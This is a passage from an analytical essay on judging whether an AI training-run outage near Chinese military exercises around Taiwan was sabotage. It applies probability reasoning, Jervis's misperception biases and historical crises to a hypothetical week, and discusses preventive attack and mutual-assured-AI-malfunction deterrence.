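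A very close match in timing is much stronger evidence. With two exercises a year, the hours just before and after each start add up to four out of 8,760, so the likelihood ratio for an outage in those hours can be at most about 2,200. If only one hostile event in ten would be timed that closely, the ratio is still about 220, enough to raise a prior of 1 in 100 to 69%. The Viasat cyberattack of 2022 was about that close to the invasion of Ukraine, so it was reasonable to suspect Russia at once. Tuesday's outage is a much looser match, because it came a day or so after the fleet deployed, and the fleet may stay out for two weeks.

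Even the dates of events need checking. 吳 (2026), in *共機再以「聯合戰備警巡」擾台 今14架次12越中線*, a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives 3 November as the day of the year's highest aircraft count, 49, while Connell gives 2 November. The dates probably differ because the ministry's daily figures cover the 24 hours to early morning and are published on the later date. Taipei is also 16 hours ahead of California in winter. An analyst who combines an American company's press release with a Taiwanese news report can easily be a day out in a window of only five days.

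### How often accidents will overlap with exercises

A coincidence that is unlikely for any one accident can be quite likely over a year. Suppose there are twelve unexplained AI events a year, all accidents, spread evenly and independent of one another. Each has about a 95% chance of falling outside both large exercises. The chance that all twelve do is 0.95^12, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one overlap is about 45%.

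If there are four unexplained AI events a year, the chance that at least one falls during a large exercise that year is 18%. With one a week, it is 93%. With twelve a year, the chance over three years is 84%. Twelve is a guess, because nobody has counted these events, but the chance is uncomfortably high across a wide range of guesses. Governments should expect an accident during a large exercise sooner or later, even if nobody ever sabotages a data centre.

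Routine patrols are so frequent that no such calculation is needed. If 70% of days are close to a patrol, eight or nine of the twelve accidents would be expected to fall on those days by chance. *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025), from Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, gives a lower rate for 2025 of three or four patrols a month, which would put at most about 55% of days close to a patrol.

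### November 2026 as a test

Four AI announcements described earlier can be set against the patrols of the same month.

| Announcement | Date | Nearest November patrol | Within two days? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss figures | 22 November | 21 November | Yes |
| Proofs of VP ≠ VNP by Anthropic and OpenAI | 23 November | 21 November | Yes |
| OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication | 24 November | 21 and 27 November | No, three days from each |
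| Anthropic's attack on post-quantum encryption | 30 November | 27 November | No |

Two of the four announcements came close to a patrol. We would expect nearly three by chance, since 70% of the month's days were that close to one. Four announcements are far too few to detect a weak connection, especially since three came on consecutive days. But it would be easy to write a story linking the major results that the American companies published on the 22nd and 23rd to the Chinese bombers that had flown near Taiwan just before.

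The answer also depends on the time zone. Anything published after 8 a.m. in San Francisco came out on the following day in Taipei. If all four were published after that time, using Taipei dates moves the proofs of VP ≠ VNP out of the window and the matrix result into it, so the count is still two but the pair is different.

Dates cannot show whether any official in Beijing or Washington connected the announcements with the patrols. Journalists, however, connected the patrols with politics. The headline of Observador's *Taiwan deteta novo aumento da atividade militar chinesa* (2026) mentioned both the 12 November patrol and the APEC summit a week later. 吳 cited scholars and observers who thought Chinese pressure was especially evident during Taiwan's election campaign.

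The timing does little to support either explanation, though both are plausible. On 52 of the 56 days from 6 October to 30 November, there had been a patrol that day or in the previous seven days, so a summit on almost any date in that period would have coincided with or closely followed one. The PLA flew very little during the summit week. Someone who believes the summit drives Chinese activity can say that Beijing applied pressure beforehand and was polite during it, but could have explained the opposite pattern just as easily.

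The large exercises are better evidence of a political trigger, because each one since 2022 followed a political event within weeks. But a fair test also has to count the political events that no exercise followed. An exercise followed the National Day speech of October 2024, but according to Connell, Beijing responded to the October 2026 speech with four official statements over five days and announced no exercise.

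### Why people see one plan

Jervis argued that governments see the behaviour of others as more centralised and coordinated than it is. They fit too many events into one pattern and are reluctant to admit that some incidents lie outside their theory. He thought this was partly because officials know that their own government's policies come out of bargaining and muddle, but see only the finished policy of a foreign government and so construct a rational purpose for it. In the example week, an American official who knows that the Pentagon does not tell OpenAI when to publish may still suppose that the PLA and a Chinese laboratory work from one timetable.

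The second tendency is for a government to see itself as the target. Jervis wrote that a government injured or threatened by another state's action is apt to believe that harming it was the purpose. Officials in Washington will feel the loss of an American training run much more than anything else that happened on Tuesday, so "they did this to us" will seem to them like an observation, although it is an inference.

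Jervis's third point is that people forget facts which fit their theory may fit another one equally well. In April 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway, but expected them to try to break out into the Atlantic. The first part of the route was the same for a breakout as for an invasion of Norway, so each hour on that course seemed to confirm what they expected, and the invasion came as a surprise. Jervis thought they should have held their view with less confidence until the ships reached a point where the two routes divided, though he did not call it foolish.

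An exercise and a blockade involve many of the same steps, and an accident can look much like careful sabotage. Evidence helps to tell them apart only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other, so more photographs of the same ships add nothing if they are equally likely in an exercise and a blockade.

Jervis also thought that people explain away contrary evidence more easily when it arrives in pieces, because each piece looks like a small exception and they don't notice how many there have been. Suppose investigators report on Wednesday that the transformer was old, on Thursday that the power company had recorded a voltage dip, and on Friday that they have found no unfamiliar logins. An official who suspects China can explain away each report as it arrives, so the adviser should put all three on one page.

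### What experiments support

Jervis took most of his cases from diplomatic history. These cases cannot show how often a bias occurs, because historians write more about errors that led to disasters than about other errors. Experiments support some of his claims better than others.

There is good evidence that people find patterns in chance events. In the Second World War, Londoners had theories about why German bombs fell where they did, and some chose where to live based on those theories. After the war, the actuary R. D. Clarke divided part of south London into 576 squares and counted the flying bombs that had landed in each. If the bombs had fallen at random, about 227 squares would have had no hits and about 99 would have had exactly two. The actual counts were 229 and 93. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, in *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), uses the bombing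 as an example of people finding causes for what was close to chance, and notes that Londoners had focused on the few clusters that fitted their theories.

People are also bad at judging whether two things are related. The same chapter describes an experiment by the psychologist Jan Smedslund in which nurses looked at 100 cards, each representing a patient, and judged whether a symptom was related to a disease. In one version, 25 patients had both, 25 had only the symptom, 25 had only the disease and 25 had neither. The disease was equally common with and without the symptom, yet 18 of 19 participants saw a relationship. More than half considered only the number of patients who had both. None of the 86 participants across the different versions showed an intuitive understanding that all four groups matter.

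Someone who judges the connection by remembering AI failures that happened during exercises is using only one of four combinations. The other three are failures without an exercise, exercises without a failure, and days with neither. The last two produce no headlines, and people seldom remember them.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that people read harm as intended. In a 2003 study, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a programme purely for profit and does not care about its effect on the environment. When the effect was harmful, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but when it was beneficial, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. The chairman foresaw the effect in both versions, so judging his intent is not quite the same as mistaking an accident for an attack.

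A committee may be no better than one analyst at judging whether the two events are connected. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran group experiments on several biases that push people towards aggressive choices, including the tendency to see intention behind others' actions. Changing how the groups were organised did not remove the bias. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that groups "don't seem to make significantly better decisions than individuals do".

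The claim that whole governments behave like people in a laboratory has the weakest support. Ministries have archives, specialists and rivals who look for each other's mistakes, which can help correct errors, but they also have secrecy and deadlines, which can make errors harder to catch. Knowing about a bias doesn't help much. The Center for the Study of Intelligence compares cognitive biases to optical illusions, which remain compelling even when the viewer knows the trick.

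So procedures work better than warnings, and Jervis suggested two that fit the example week. One is to state in advance what evidence would count against a theory, as the adviser did for Monday's ships. The other is to assign someone to prove an unpopular theory, preferably someone who believes it. His example was the Soviet ships that carried missiles to Cuba in 1962, which had unusually large hatches and rode high in the water, a sign of bulky but light cargo. He thought only a person determined to show that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice. On Wednesday evening the adviser could give two analysts the same evidence and ask one to prove that China planned all three events and the other to prove that they are unrelated.

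### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied the opposite failure, a government missing a plan that does exist. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States even though it had been reading some of Japan's secret messages. She called evidence that pointed to the coming attack a **signal** and the mass of misleading or irrelevant evidence **noise**.

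Noise in this sense includes good information. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that American intelligence had reasons to think Japan might strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and that earlier false alarms had lowered America's guard. Japan did attack the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor.

A message intercepted before the attack on Pearl Harbor shows the difficulty. On 24 September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. Americans had translated the request by 9 October. It looked like a bombing plan after the attack, but beforehand it was one of many Japanese requests for information about ships in ports around the Pacific. It was more detailed than the others, but some officers thought the detail reflected thoroughness or was a way to shorten reports.

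Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, different American offices held different clues and nobody saw them all, so it is fair to cite the attack as a reason to put scattered clues together, as people often do. But in November 1941 the clues fit several explanations, and only the attack showed which was right. A government that connects every pair of clues will suspect many plots, most of them false, and false alarms helped obscure the real warnings in 1941.

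When officials add AI to the list of things they watch near Taiwan, every outage and announcement becomes a possible clue about the PLA, though nearly all of them will be unrelated to it. To judge Tuesday's outage, analysts need to know how many similar outages there were in the past year and what the PLA was doing each time.

Repeated reports of the same clue can also mislead an analyst. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor with a mathematical model, distinguishes between independent and correlated signals when an analyst updates an estimate. Suppose three agencies each report that the outage looks deliberate, and each report is four times as likely if the outage was deliberate as if it wasn't. If the agencies worked independently, the combined likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and a prior of 1 in 100 rises to 39%. If all three heard it from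 the same employee of the power company, the ratio is still 4 and the estimate rises to only 4%. When agencies are hiding their sources from one another, an adviser may need to ask bluntly where each report came from.

### The best case for assuming a link

Some people think an adviser should presume a connection until somebody disproves it. The first of two good arguments for this is that states plan to combine cyberattacks with military force, as Russia did in 2022. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and had been inside some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement.

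Taiwan's National Security Bureau said China carried out 40 joint combat readiness patrols in 2025 and that cyberattacks intensified on 23 of those occasions, according to TechRepublic's *China Launched 2.6M Daily Cyberattacks on Taiwan in 2025*. The bureau described "a certain extent of correlation", as CyberScoop quotes it. A spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office dismissed the bureau's report and accused Taiwan's government of fabricating rumours, according to Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*.

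The figure of 23 out of 40 is more useful than any single coincidence, but it covers only two of the nurses' four combinations. It leaves out how often attacks intensified on days without a patrol. If they did so on half of those days, chance alone would produce 23 or more about one time in five. If they did so on a quarter, 23 would be almost impossible by chance, and the bureau would have strong evidence of a link. Even then, the finding would concern attacks on Taiwan, which China has good reason to coordinate with patrols around the island. It would be little help in interpreting a training run in the United States.

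The other argument is that a government may not have time to wait for proof. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense warned in 2025 that China's patrols reduce its early-warning and response time. If the outage were the opening move of an attack, a two-week forensic investigation would finish after the war had begun. On this view, a government should accept that it will often link unrelated events, because the greater danger is missing a real connection.

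Both arguments are partly right. The first shows that China could attack American infrastructure at the start of a war. It supports a high probability that a hostile event would happen close to the time of military action, which the limits worked out above already set at 100%. It also justifies a higher prior for power and communications networks, where investigators have found Chinese hackers. It does less to raise the prior for a training run, because stopping one would not help the PLA land troops or close a port. It would also alert American defenders, who might then find the access that China had saved for something more useful.

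How sure a government needs to be that the two events are connected depends on what it plans to do. Officials can put other sites on alert because an attack is possible, without believing that one has happened. But people may mistake this precaution for evidence. Once every American data centre is on alert, someone new to the discussion may assume that somebody has good reason to think China was responsible.

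A real combined attack would also give the adviser more evidence than one outage. If the PLA meant to attack Taiwan this week, it would be more likely to target Taiwanese communications, ports and military networks than an American laboratory. If those are all working normally on Wednesday evening, the outage and the exercises are less likely to be parts of one plan, though they would also be working normally if the PLA planned a blockade for next month.

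### What to tell the minister on Wednesday

Suppose the adviser starts with a 1% chance that the outage had a hostile cause, and assumes that attackers would time half of all hostile events to coincide with a fleet like Monday's. The fleet's presence then raises that chance to about 5%.

Evidence from the site can move that figure much further than the ships did. Suppose the power failed first and engineers find a burnt-out transformer, which they might expect after half of all accidents and 5% of hostile acts. The estimate then falls to about 0.6%. If they instead find an intruder's login on the system that controls the power, which they might expect after 2% of accidents and 40% of hostile acts, the estimate rises to about 53%. These inputs are invented too, but they show why the next telephone call should go to the engineers.

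An intruder's login would not by itself show a connection to the exercises. The intruder might be Chinese and unaware of the ships, or might be someone who had read about them on Monday night. To connect the login with the fleet, investigators would need evidence such as orders, shared timing across several targets, or tools that only one military or intelligence service uses.

Wednesday's announcement should be left out of the calculation. If one Chinese laboratory or another makes a striking claim every other week, a claim in the same week as an outage can at most double the odds of any explanation for the outage. The announcement is also not evidence of who was near a transformer in America on Tuesday.

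The adviser can tell the minister that the timing is the only evidence of a link, that it leaves the chance of sabotage at around one in twenty, and that the site inspection or the state of Taiwan's networks could change this assessment overnight. If the minister asks whether it is a coincidence, the adviser can say that it probably is, and that such a coincidence was likely within a few years anyway.

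## How Washington, Beijing and Taipei may read the same week

By Thursday of the example week, the adviser thinks the outage was probably an accident and the ships are probably training. Suppose Washington takes precautions anyway. An official says on television that the outage may have been sabotage. The government tells large AI sites and some military commands to disconnect from the internet, and American forces in the Pacific go on higher alert. Washington says nothing publicly about the ships.

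An adviser in Washington could defend all of this, but officials in Beijing and Taipei know different things and have different worries, so they may draw conclusions that nobody in Washington intended. Two crises between China and the United States, in 1999 and 2001, offer some evidence of how the two governments interpret accidents. No government has faced a week like this one, so most of the rest of this section is inference.

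| American step | What Washington means | Beijing's worst reading | Taipei's worst reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggesting sabotage | The cause is still unknown | A pretext for sending forces or tightening chip controls | Washington cares more about its laboratories than about Taiwan |
| Disconnecting networks | Keep intruders out | Washington expects retaliation for an attack it is about to make | Washington knows of a threat that it hasn't shared |
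| Higher alert | Be ready in case the ships are not training | Preparation to strike | War is days away |
| Silence about the ships | They look routine | Washington is hiding its plans | Washington will not help |

### Washington

American officials will want reassurance from Beijing, but most assurances it can offer are weak evidence. A guilty government and an innocent one would both deny sabotage, so a denial should barely change their estimate of whether Beijing was responsible. An announced end date for the exercise is stronger evidence, because a government planning a blockade would soon have to break its word in public. Governments do break such promises, though, as Belarus did when it extended its joint exercise with Russia just before the invasion of Ukraine.

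China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" in three situations: if Taiwan secedes, if a major incident would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted". None of these concerns chips or AI, which is slight evidence that Beijing would not start a war over a training run. But Beijing alone decides when the conditions are met, and an official who already expects an attack could not rule one out from the law.

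Some American officials will also be inclined to interpret Wednesday's claim from the Chinese laboratory in the most drastic way. The Washington Times (2025) reported Mitre's warning to senators that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's "AI czar", as saying that neither country could risk the other gaining a decisive advantage.

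### Beijing

Unlike Washington, Chinese leaders may know that they did not order any sabotage. They would then look for another explanation for the accusation, and an honest American mistake is only one possibility. But Xi Jinping could sincerely deny an operation that somebody in China had carried out. Documents leaked in February 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked foreign targets for state agencies, showed how much of this work private contractors do.

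Disconnecting networks is the hardest American step to interpret. A government does it to keep intruders out, but might also do it before launching its own cyberattack, because it would expect retaliation. In its 2018 cyber strategy, the Pentagon promised to "defend forward" by disrupting hostile activity at its source, so a Chinese official could reasonably think that American defence includes entering Chinese networks. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time, so Beijing, like Washington, can see itself as the victim.

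Suppose an analyst in Beijing starts with a 1% chance that the United States is preparing to attack, and thinks the accusation, the disconnection and the alert are each three times as likely if it is preparing to attack as if it is not. If the analyst treats them as independent warnings, the estimate rises to about 21%. But one meeting in Washington probably produced all three for the same reason, and an analyst who counts them as a single warning would raise the estimate only to about 3%.

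Beijing may also be reading American proposals that Washington has never adopted. On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. The report recommends an exercise to work out when and how Washington might block a Chinese AGI project. Stokes described strikes on data centres as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

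Eight days later, the headlines had lost much of that caution. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the report to American readers as a call to get ready. On the same day, the Chinese news portal 中华网 published *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), which translates as "'Reckless in the extreme': US think tank even proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres". A Chinese official who remembers that headline in the example week will find the American alert more worrying. But there is no public evidence that any senior official read the article, and China's intelligence services can read the report itself.

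### Taipei

Taiwan's government has to decide what American silence about the ships means. Washington may consider the fleet routine, be too busy with the outage to comment, be waiting for better evidence, or be talking privately to Beijing. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the US law that governs relations with the island, calls any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force a matter "of grave concern". It requires the president to inform Congress promptly of a threat, but it doesn't commit the United States to fight.

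Taiwanese officials have reasons to fear that Washington will abandon them. In December 1978 the American ambassador woke President Chiang Ching-kuo in the middle of the night to tell him that the United States would recognise Beijing. President Carter announced it a few hours later. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also mention more recent doubts about whether Washington would risk war for the island.

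Taipei can infer almost nothing from Washington's silence about an ordinary patrol, because there are several a month and Washington seldom comments on them. It would learn more from silence after it had privately asked for a statement. If Taipei concludes that it is alone, it may call up reserves or ask for help in public. Beijing could then think Washington had arranged the call-up, even though American silence caused it.

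### How the two governments read earlier accidents

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American bomber dropped five guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office a few hundred metres away. Its officers had used an unreliable method to locate the office, and the databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old address.

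President Clinton apologised publicly, but Chinese state television did not show the apology until 11 May. President Jiang Zemin refused to take Clinton's call until 14 May. Crowds threw stones at the US embassy in Beijing. When an American envoy came in June to explain the mistake, the Chinese government rejected the explanation as unconvincing. Many Chinese people did not believe that a country with such accurate weapons could bomb the wrong building. Twenty-five years later, Xi wrote in a Serbian newspaper that NATO had "flagrantly bombed" the Chinese embassy.

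The same reasoning could apply to the example week. The better a laboratory's reputation, the harder a foreign government may find it to believe that a burnt-out electrical transformer stopped the laboratory's most important project.

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base. Each government blamed the other's pilot. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after receiving an American letter that said "very sorry" twice, once for the pilot's death and once for landing without permission. Beijing could present the letter as an apology, while Washington could say it had not admitted fault.

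The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has pointed out that Beijing allowed large anti-American protests in 1999 and prevented them in 2001. Beijing therefore had some control over how hard it would be to compromise.

In both cases Beijing believed, or at least said, that the United States was to blame, and neither dispute led to fighting. Beijing's belief about the 1999 case lasted for decades, but it didn't prevent a settlement. By December of that year the United States had agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy, and China $2.87 million for damage to American diplomatic buildings. These cases are evidence against the idea that a misread accident soon becomes a war. But there are only two of them, the dead were Chinese both times, and neither government thought it was about to fall permanently behind. They are weaker evidence of how Washington would react to an apparent Chinese attack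 on something as valuable as its leading AI project.

### What reaches Xi Jinping

Some American specialists on the PLA later concluded that officers had given China's leaders a misleading account of the 2001 collision. The removal of senior officers since then could make that problem worse. Two of the expelled generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, were among the few with combat experience. Morris and colleagues note that Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in political work and discipline, is now the only serving general on the Politburo, the party's top group of about two dozen leaders. They also question how much confidence Xi has in his remaining commanders.

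A frightened officer may hide a mistake. If one of Monday's ships sailed closer to Taiwan than its orders allowed, its captain has good reason to report that the Taiwanese navy approached first. Fear also affects warnings, but its effect is hard to predict. An intelligence officer might exaggerate American preparations, since few people lose their jobs for being too vigilant, or play them down if Xi is known to want a quiet week.

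Stalin's experience before the German invasion of June 1941 is a warning. He had repeatedly purged his military intelligence service. Its chief that spring, Filipp Golikov, passed on many reports of German preparations but told Stalin what he already thought, that reports predicting an attack before the defeat of Britain were probably disinformation.

The purges could also make Xi better informed. He may have removed some officers because they had lied to him about corruption or readiness, and he may now check what their successors tell him against other sources. Nobody outside the leadership knows which effect is stronger, and the published evidence shows who lost their posts but not what information reaches Xi. An adviser should not assume that Xi knows about an American signal just because a PLA radar operator saw it.

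### From misreading to war in five steps

Misreading alone doesn't start a war. The argument that it could do so in the example week needs five premises.

1. Leaders believe that AI gives a lasting first-mover advantage.
2. They believe that the rival is close to getting it.
3. They think that the chance to act is closing.
4. They take the rival's protective steps for preparations to attack.
5. Neither side can back down in public.

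If each premise has a 50% chance of being true once the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.5^5, or about 3%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. Even if all five are true, leaders could decide not to attack. These figures are invented, but they show how much modest disagreements about each premise change the combined probability.

The first three premises concern preventive attack. In a working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, looked at how AGI might tempt states into it. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in RAND's version of the study:

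- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect;
- how well the available kinds of preventive action would work;
- what those actions would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival, or extreme demands from it, will come anyway.

According to the study, the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. They would also have to think that force could prevent this without leading to a general war. Slower change is safer because a state that expects to catch up has less reason to risk using force.

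Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but they think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what AGI could do, while a state without it would have to rely on a forecast. In the example week, this finding makes an American response to Wednesday's Chinese claim as important to consider as Chinese sabotage on Tuesday. If an American laboratory already had AGI and the Chinese claim looked true, Washington would stand to lose its monopoly.

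### Would leaders believe it?

American politicians often talk as if the first premise were true. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should, for the same reason, expect a rational rival to see the race as a threat to its survival, and perhaps to attack. The paper allows three exceptions: the rival might not understand what is at stake, the project might stay secret, or the rival might think it can still win.

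Beijing's view is less clear. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up the Chinese government's priorities but is not yet the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that Chinese experts mostly see gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence.

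Leaders may well dismiss the claims, as Rendall and his co-authors argued. That objection is strong for now but could weaken quickly. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* raises the possibility that leaders first take AGI seriously during a Taiwan conflict, and then start attacking chip plants and data centres. The cryptography discoveries of December 2026 also gave intelligence officials a concrete reason to care, which forecasts had not.

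A government can believe that an early lead matters without believing that it will last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* distinguishes temporary gains from leads that reinforce themselves, and warns that governments that confuse the two can overreact to a lead that would have faded. In the RAND exercises described in Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential*, players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which suggests that beliefs about an early lead affect policy.

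### Would they know how close the rival was?

The second premise requires judging a rival laboratory's progress. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AGI is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because the work happens inside commercial clouds. Mazarr takes this as a reason for restraint, since intelligence on a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war and there is no obvious threshold at which to start one.

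That objection holds only if leaders demand good evidence. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely to prevent a future threat from weapons that turned out not to exist. Its intelligence was poor, but many officials were confident in it, and uncertainty made some more willing to act. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and could not strike back at American cities, so the case shows only that poor intelligence can't be relied on to restrain leaders when other restraints are missing.

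China may be better informed than Americans assume. IAPS expects it to track American projects closely and doubts that American security could prevent this. In the example week, successful Chinese spying might ease tensions. If Beijing already knew that the failed run was training an ordinary model, it would have less reason to think that Washington was hiding a breakthrough behind a story about a transformer.

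### Would they feel that time was running out?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick give the best-developed case for the third premise. American AI depends on Taiwanese chips, and although TSMC is building plants in Arizona, they doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. A Chinese leader who wanted to slow American AI by cutting off those chips would therefore do more damage by acting sooner. They add that Xi has told the PLA to be ready for an invasion by 2027, and that both Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028.

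They also say that politics will remain the main influence on Beijing's decision, and they list reasons for Xi to wait, including a weak economy and doubts about the PLA's readiness. Beijing would also be at war immediately, but the American lead would shrink only over months or years, because cutting off new chips would not switch off the ones already in American data centres.

The main objection is that both countries have nuclear weapons. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explains why AGI is unlikely to remove this deterrent. An attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off any network. If the strike failed even slightly, the attacker could lose several cities.

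The American response to China's first bomb supports Fearon on this point. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could build a bomb, and asked Moscow whether it would help. They decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States accepted a large and lasting change in the balance of power when China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

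Nuclear weapons make a bombing raid on an American or Chinese data centre very unlikely, but they do less to prevent sabotage that the attacker hopes to deny. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might expect a limited strike, perhaps by cyberattack, to stay limited. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent a shift in power. They think governments would be most tempted to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

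### When protection looks like preparation

The fourth premise is a form of the security dilemma. Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when the two look alike. If they look different, a state can protect itself without frightening anyone, for example by building a bomb shelter under a data centre. Bombers flown to Japan to protect American forces could also attack China. Disconnecting a network falls between these cases, because a state might do it when expecting an attack or when planning one.

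In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to deter AI rivals that could make the fourth premise much easier to satisfy. They called it **mutual assured AI malfunction** (MAIM), after the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, using methods that Mazarr describes as ranging from secretly degrading training runs to physically damaging data centres. Every government would know this and so hold back.

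The proponents make a serious case that no major power would let a rival build something that could dominate it, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone writes them into policy. If that is right, governments are better off understanding the threat in advance than discovering it in a crisis. Sabotaging a training run would also kill fewer people than a war. The proponents combine the threat with steps to keep AI out of terrorists' hands, and they suggest building data centres away from cities and making clear how each side would escalate.

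Successful secret sabotage looks like an accident, so a government that expects sabotage will find accidents more suspicious, even if nobody has sabotaged anything. The earlier table of priors shows how large this effect could be. If both governments had announced a policy of degrading each other's training runs, an adviser who had thought 1 in 1,000 unexplained failures was hostile might reasonably raise that starting estimate to 1 in 20. With Monday's fleet nearby, the highest possible estimate would then be 35% instead of 1%.

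A sabotage policy also makes public statements harder to trust. A government that wanted to look capable of MAIM could take credit for a transformer failure it didn't cause, much as Iran claimed to have destroyed an Amazon site that had already been offline for months. One that had carried out an attack might stay silent to avoid retaliation. Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, notes that covert attacks are hard to deter by threatening punishment, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

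Mazarr first questions whether MAIM's threat of attack is credible. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to block the attack. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM depends on both sides being willing to strike first, whereas nuclear peace depended on both sides' ability to retaliate after an attack.

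The argument about hundreds of targets is strongest against a plan to destroy a whole national AI industry. Stopping one training run would take a far smaller attack, but the laboratory could restart the run from a saved copy once it had working machines, so the delay might last only days or weeks. MAIM therefore seems to offer a choice between a threat too large to believe and one too small to achieve much. Even the smaller threat would raise suspicions of sabotage whenever an outage ran long.

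RAND's alternatives are meant to make AI projects harder to stop. Mazarr proposes formal promises not to attack the other side's AI, along with better protection and backup sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends building enough resilience to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it first. With backup sites, Tuesday's outage would have delayed the laboratory only briefly, and a Chinese saboteur would have had less reason to cause it. Mazarr's confidence also depends on AI improving through many small steps over a long period. OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining during 2026 somewhat weakens that view, though one company's progress doesn't refute it.

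### Could both sides still back down?

Leaders who make public threats can lose support at home if they back down. If the president blames China on Thursday for the outage, an engineer's report on Saturday that the transformer was faulty will embarrass the White House. Xi would face a similar problem if he had promised to punish a false accusation. The wording of the 2001 letter shows one way to avoid this problem. Kennedy used another in the Cuban missile crisis when he privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, a deal the public did not learn about for years.

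Such exits are easier to find when nobody has made a specific accusation. Officials who have said only "We are investigating the cause" can still accept any answer, whereas saying "China attacked us" commits them to one, and they may then look for evidence to support it.

The last objection is that wars almost never begin by accident. The historian Evan Luard examined wars since 1400 and found none that started without at least one side deliberately choosing it. The political scientist Dan Reiter looked at 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and counted only three in which a state attacked mainly because it expected to be attacked very soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

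This is good evidence that alarm alone seldom leads to war, and it should lower estimates for the example week. But a deliberate choice can rest on a false report. On 4 August 1964, two days after a real attack by North Vietnamese boats, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a second one. Historians now agree that the second attack almost certainly never happened, and that nervous crews had misread their radar and sonar. President Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and three days later Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia. His administration had been considering a wider war for months, which helps explain why so few people in Washington checked the report.

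## What crisis exercises have shown

Several research institutes have run exercises in which players act as senior officials, receive a briefing about an imaginary crisis that resembles parts of the example week, and decide what to advise. Their answers are weaker evidence than what governments have done in real crises, but better than one analyst's guess, because players argue with each other and sometimes notice problems that the organisers missed.

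### An attack with no known culprit

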